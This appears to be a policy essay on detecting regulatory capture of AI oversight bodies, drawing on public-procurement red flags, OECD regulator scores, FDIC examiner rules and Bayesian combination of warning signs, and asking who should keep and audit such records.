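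The content of the criticism matters more. In its May and October reviews, METR criticized Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion that the risk was low. A lenient evaluator might write the same thing, but so might a strict one if the risk really was low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company would have more reason to block a finding like that than a complaint about survey design.

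Another sign is how a company treats an evaluator that has criticized it. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October, five months after METR had called its evidence inadequate. We would expect a company that punished criticism to do the opposite. But politicians and the press were demanding outside checks on AI companies at the time, so a better test would be whether METR keeps that access once the attention fades.

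## Can the signs be combined into an early warning?

Few of the signs mean much alone, but several together might. No one appears to have built an early-warning system for capture of AI oversight bodies and tested it against the bodies' later decisions. The nearest equivalents come from public purchasing, utility regulation and bank supervision.

### Red flags in public contracts

Governments buy goods and services through tenders, in which companies bid for a contract. A corrupt official who wants a particular company to win can avoid an open tender, give rivals only a few days to bid, or judge the bids on vague criteria. Each of these choices leaves a record but may have an innocent cause, so investigators treat them as "red flags", signs of risk rather than proof.

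Fazekas and Kocsis (2017), in *Uncovering High-Level Corruption*, built two measures of corruption from official data on 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries between 2009 and 2014. One is whether a contract in a competitive market attracts only one bid. The other combines several red flags into a score.

Such scores are hard to check because most corruption is never discovered. Wherever governments publish their contracts, researchers can test whether the other flags predict single bids, but a single bid is only a sign of corruption, since some jobs have just one capable supplier. Researchers who built a similar index from Hungarian contracts found that companies with higher scores were more profitable. We would expect this if they were overcharging, though well-run companies also make higher profits.

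Francesco Decarolis and Cristina Giorgiantonio used an outcome closer to corruption itself, whether police had ever investigated a company's owners or top managers for it. Few others can repeat this test because police files are confidential. Convictions would be stronger evidence, but courts deal with only a small part of corruption, usually years later.

### Scores for regulators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, scores the bodies that regulate energy, telecoms, rail, air transport and water by averaging equally weighted answers to a standard questionnaire. *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* covers 149 regulators in 42 countries. The questions on independence concern staff, budget and relations with the government, and are meant to cover practice as well as law.

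According to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*, the average independence score rose from 4.11 to 4.14 out of 6 between 2018 and 2023. The average may hide larger changes at individual regulators. The scores also come from a questionnaire that the OECD repeats every five years, so it would miss most of what happened over a few months at the American testing centre in 2026.

The same survey is more useful for judging how common a suspicious arrangement is. Governments nominate the leaders of 59% of telecoms regulators without using an independent selection panel, so the same practice at an AI body would be weak evidence of political control. The OECD offers its scores as a way to compare regulators with good practice (*Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*). It does not appear to have tested whether regulators with low scores later make more lenient decisions.

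Proposals for AI are less developed. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Moritz von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, recommends that AI regulators disclose their substantive meetings with companies and consider making staff wait at least two years before joining companies they oversaw. It also proposes an independent body to monitor industry influence, and regular reviews of who took part in consultations and whether the results served the public. The brief does not specify how much influence should raise an alarm. Neither its safeguards nor the measures proposed in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* have been tested as predictors of capture.

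### A tripwire at a bank regulator

The FDIC, a US bank supervisor, has had a simple warning rule since 2004. If an examiner leaves to work for a bank where they led an examination in the previous 18 months, officials must review the examiner's working papers and check that the evidence supported the conclusions.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this warning could easily be missed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) reports that the FDIC had no process for finding out where departing examiners were going. In 1993, 11 years before it introduced the reviews, the FDIC had dropped a requirement to report new jobs because it thought the rule was not worth the trouble of enforcing. It also deleted most working papers on soundly rated banks after one examination cycle, so nobody could have searched them for a pattern over several years.

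According to GAO, the FDIC has since started asking examiners about their plans and now keeps the papers for three cycles. The audit checked whether the safeguards operated as intended, but it did not test whether examiners who left for banks had been lenient, so it provides no likelihood ratio for the sign.

### Adding up the signs

Combining signs is simple if they are independent, meaning that one sign does not make another more likely among captured bodies or among sound ones. The odds of capture are multiplied by each sign's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in captured bodies than in independent ones. Suppose 10% of bodies are captured, and one body shows three signs with ratios of 2, 3 and 1.5:

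1/9 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance that the body is captured.

But suppose the first sign is the sudden departure of a testing centre's director and the second is a sharp cut in the time it spends on each model. If both followed from one minister's decision, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Counting only the stronger gives

1/9 × 3 × 1.5 = 1/2

or a 33% chance. This is a rough correction, and the right answer probably lies between the two figures. All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated them for AI bodies.

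The absence of signs matters too. Suppose observers also looked for three other signs, each found in 60% of captured bodies and 30% of independent ones, and saw none of them. Each absence multiplies the odds of capture by 40/70, so together they would reduce the 50% estimate to about 16%. A critic who mentioned only the three signs that did appear would make capture look about three times as likely as the full evidence suggests.

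Watching more signs also produces more false alarms. If each of six unrelated signs turns up by chance in 10% of independent bodies every year, 47% of those bodies will show at least one sign in a year, but only 11% will show two or more.

### A small set of measures

The measures below are based on signs that researchers have linked to lenient decisions or worse outcomes in other industries. The last measure concerns political control.

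| What to count | Public source | How often | Comparison group | Innocent explanation | Leads or lags? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' grades for past or likely future employers | None yet; an inspector could publish totals without names | Yearly | Colleagues' grades for the same developers | The testers know those models better | Lags the first lenient grades, but can lead a job move |
| Audits in which the developer chose the auditor and negotiated the fee | Audit reports, if they disclose the terms | Every contract | Audits in which someone else chose the auditor | Few firms are qualified | Leads |
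| Days allowed for testing before release | Reports by developers and testers | Every release | Models that testers had for longer | A minor update needs less testing | Leads |
| Advisers with ties to only one developer | Declarations of interest | On appointment, then yearly | Advisers with no ties or with ties to several rivals | The adviser already admired the product | Leads |
| Differences between two centres' grades for the same model | Reports by both centres | Every shared model | The other centre | One centre has better engineers | Lags lenient grades, but can lead harm |
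| Early departures of a body's head, and the length of any vacancy | Official announcements | Continuously | Similar bodies abroad, and the same body under earlier governments | Retirement or a normal change of government | Either |

Publishing these figures side by side would be better than averaging them into one score. The weights for an average would be guesses, and a body could offset one alarming result with five reassuring ones.

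The table leaves out industry's influence on the drafting of rules, because a company's suggestion may improve a rule. Regulators can make that influence easier to judge. Von Knebel describes how Peru's telecoms and energy regulators publish each final decision with a table of the comments they received and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

Most of the measures need records that do not exist or that outsiders cannot see. Testing centres would have to log who tested each model, how long they spent on it, and any past or prospective jobs they have with developers. Auditors would have to disclose their fees, their hours and the share of their income from each client.

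Advisers would have to declare their ties company by company. Two centres that compare grades could submit their results to a third party before discussing them. Anyone could start tracking departures and vacancies today with only a dated list.

### Too few cases, and people who adapt

Nobody can yet calculate reliable likelihood ratios from data on AI oversight bodies. If there were 20 such bodies, two of them captured, and a sign appeared in one of those two, its observed frequency among captured bodies would be 50%. That result would be equally likely (18%) whether the sign's true frequency among captured bodies was 10% or 90%. Researchers would also have to know which two were captured, and people seldom agree about that.

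AI oversight bodies also have short histories. Even the oldest state-backed testing centre would have only three yearly readings by now, and a new body's first years may be unusual. Ratios from older industries may not apply to AI.

People also change their behaviour once they know what others are counting. An official who knows that investigators look for contracts with only one bidder can ask a friendly company to submit a second bid that is meant to lose. Similarly, many US federal employees apparently kept their pay just below the level at which the cooling-off rule applied.

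A developer could hire a tester through an intermediary to avoid triggering a warning. GAO warns that law firms, consultancies and accountants may offer jobs to examiners on behalf of their bank clients. A developer could also give a testing centre many days with a model but withhold the tools needed to test it properly. Staff at the centre who wanted to look strict could give harsh grades for trivial faults.

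Some of this adaptation is welcome. If a developer allows three more weeks of testing to improve its published figure, the testers can use those weeks. Unannounced checks are harder to prepare for. For example, an outsider could repeat a random sample of a centre's tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, without telling anyone in advance which ones.

### A closer look instead of a verdict

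A false accusation can harm a sound overseer. The OECD's *Reputation as a safeguard for SAI independence* finds that attacks on the reputation of national audit offices often come before efforts to remove their leaders, weaken their legal autonomy or restrict their budgets. The finding draws partly on cases that audit offices themselves reported as threats, and it does not include how many attacks were not followed by such efforts.

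Yackee found that organisations dealing with the FDA were quicker to allege capture when they had lost the argument. If AI bodies are similar, a wrong claim that developers had captured a testing centre could give a hostile minister an excuse to replace its director. A developer could make the same claim to discredit a harsh report.

The best answer to this objection is to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, as the FDIC does with its working papers. At a 33% chance of capture, two out of three bodies that trigger the alarm are sound. Dismissing their directors would be unjust, but repeating some of their tests would take only a few weeks.

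A repeat can also be much stronger evidence than the alarm that prompted it. Suppose a repeat would find unexplained leniency at 80% of captured bodies and 8% of independent ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. Finding such leniency would raise the chance of capture from 33% to 83%. Finding none would lower it to about 10%, its level before the alarm.

The response should become more demanding as the evidence becomes more direct. When one sign appears, whoever keeps the record could ask the body for an explanation and publish its reply beside the figure. Two signs with no obvious common cause would justify having an outsider repeat a sample of the body's work, starting with the decisions that raised concern. Meanwhile, staff with a conflict of interest should stay out of those decisions.

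If the repeat finds leniency that the body cannot explain, a legislature or inspector general should open a formal inquiry with the power to demand letters and drafts. These documents are the most likely to contain evidence of who wanted the leniency and how they got it. Removing the body's leaders or reassigning its work should normally wait for the inquiry's result.

The legislature should immediately question any government order to stop publishing, even if no other sign has appeared. Otherwise an overseer under pressure could avoid triggering any warning by releasing nothing.

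### Who should keep the record?

National audit offices are strong candidates because many can demand government files and because they deal with every part of government. Moss and Carpenter cite Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz's argument that industries find it harder to capture an institution with a general remit than one that handles a single issue. Livermore and Revesz were writing about the White House office that reviews new regulations, but their reasoning also applies to audit offices.

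Auditors can also learn things that no public document contains. In GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), FDIC examiners said that managers sometimes altered their reports without consulting them or documenting the change. Softened findings like these can appear before enforcement figures fall. Audit offices can then press for changes for years. In June 2026, GAO (2026) was still urging the FDIC to rotate certain managers between banks, two years after identifying the lack of rotation as a weakness.

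But audits are slow. GAO worked on its first FDIC report from April 2016 to September 2020, which is longer than any state-backed AI testing centre has existed. GAO reviewed examination files from only ten banks and could not generalise from them. An audit office would be better at checking a running record once a year than at building one after a scandal.

Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and waste inside US government agencies, are closer to the work and can see drafts and emails. But the president can dismiss many of them, which makes them less reliable when the suspected pressure comes from the White House. Legislators can summon officials to testify in public, but a governing majority may not want to embarrass its own ministers.

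Journalists can move faster, and they uncovered much of what the public knows about the American testing centre's troubles in 2026. They often depend on unnamed sources who may have their own motives, but their work can still change what politicians do. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of the early twentieth century in which US lawmakers were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after an investigative article on the issue appeared.

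Researchers are best placed to choose fair comparison groups and publish their methods, but they rarely have access to confidential files. One sensible arrangement would have a university group maintain the public figures and an audit office check the confidential ones. Company safety boards and private evaluators would mostly fall outside this arrangement, because audit offices generally examine public spending. The record for those bodies would depend on what the companies and evaluators agreed to disclose, unless a law required more.

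### Who monitors the monitors?

The people who keep the records can lose their independence too. IDI, an international organisation that supports national audit offices, found that these offices' independence had declined for the third survey in a row. In its 2023 survey, 10% of respondents reported interference with the leaders of their audit office.

Since 2019, IDI has run a scheme through which audit offices can report threats to their independence. IDI reviews each report and then responds, according to its *SAI Independence Rapid Advocacy Mechanism (SIRAM)*. The problems described there include weaker protection against dismissal, government interference in budgets and limits on publishing results. These closely resemble the signs of political control at AI testing bodies. By the end of 2025 the scheme had received 48 reports, according to IDI's *Work Stream Annual Report 2025 Independent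 SAIs* (2026). The number could rise because governments are interfering more or because more offices have heard of the scheme, and a count of complaints about an AI regulator has the same weakness.

AI testing centres could set up a similar scheme through their international network. A director could report pressure in confidence, and the other centres could ask the government concerned for an explanation. But those centres also answer to governments, and some would hesitate to criticise an ally.

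A monitor's independence depends on more than formal protection. OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* argues that the conduct of legislatures, courts and civil society groups can matter as much as the law. Even a well-protected office can stop work for reasons unrelated to its findings. When a lapse in US government funding shut down GAO's operations, GAO announced on its website that it could not publish reports until funding resumed. People who are not paid by the same government should therefore hold at least one copy of the record.
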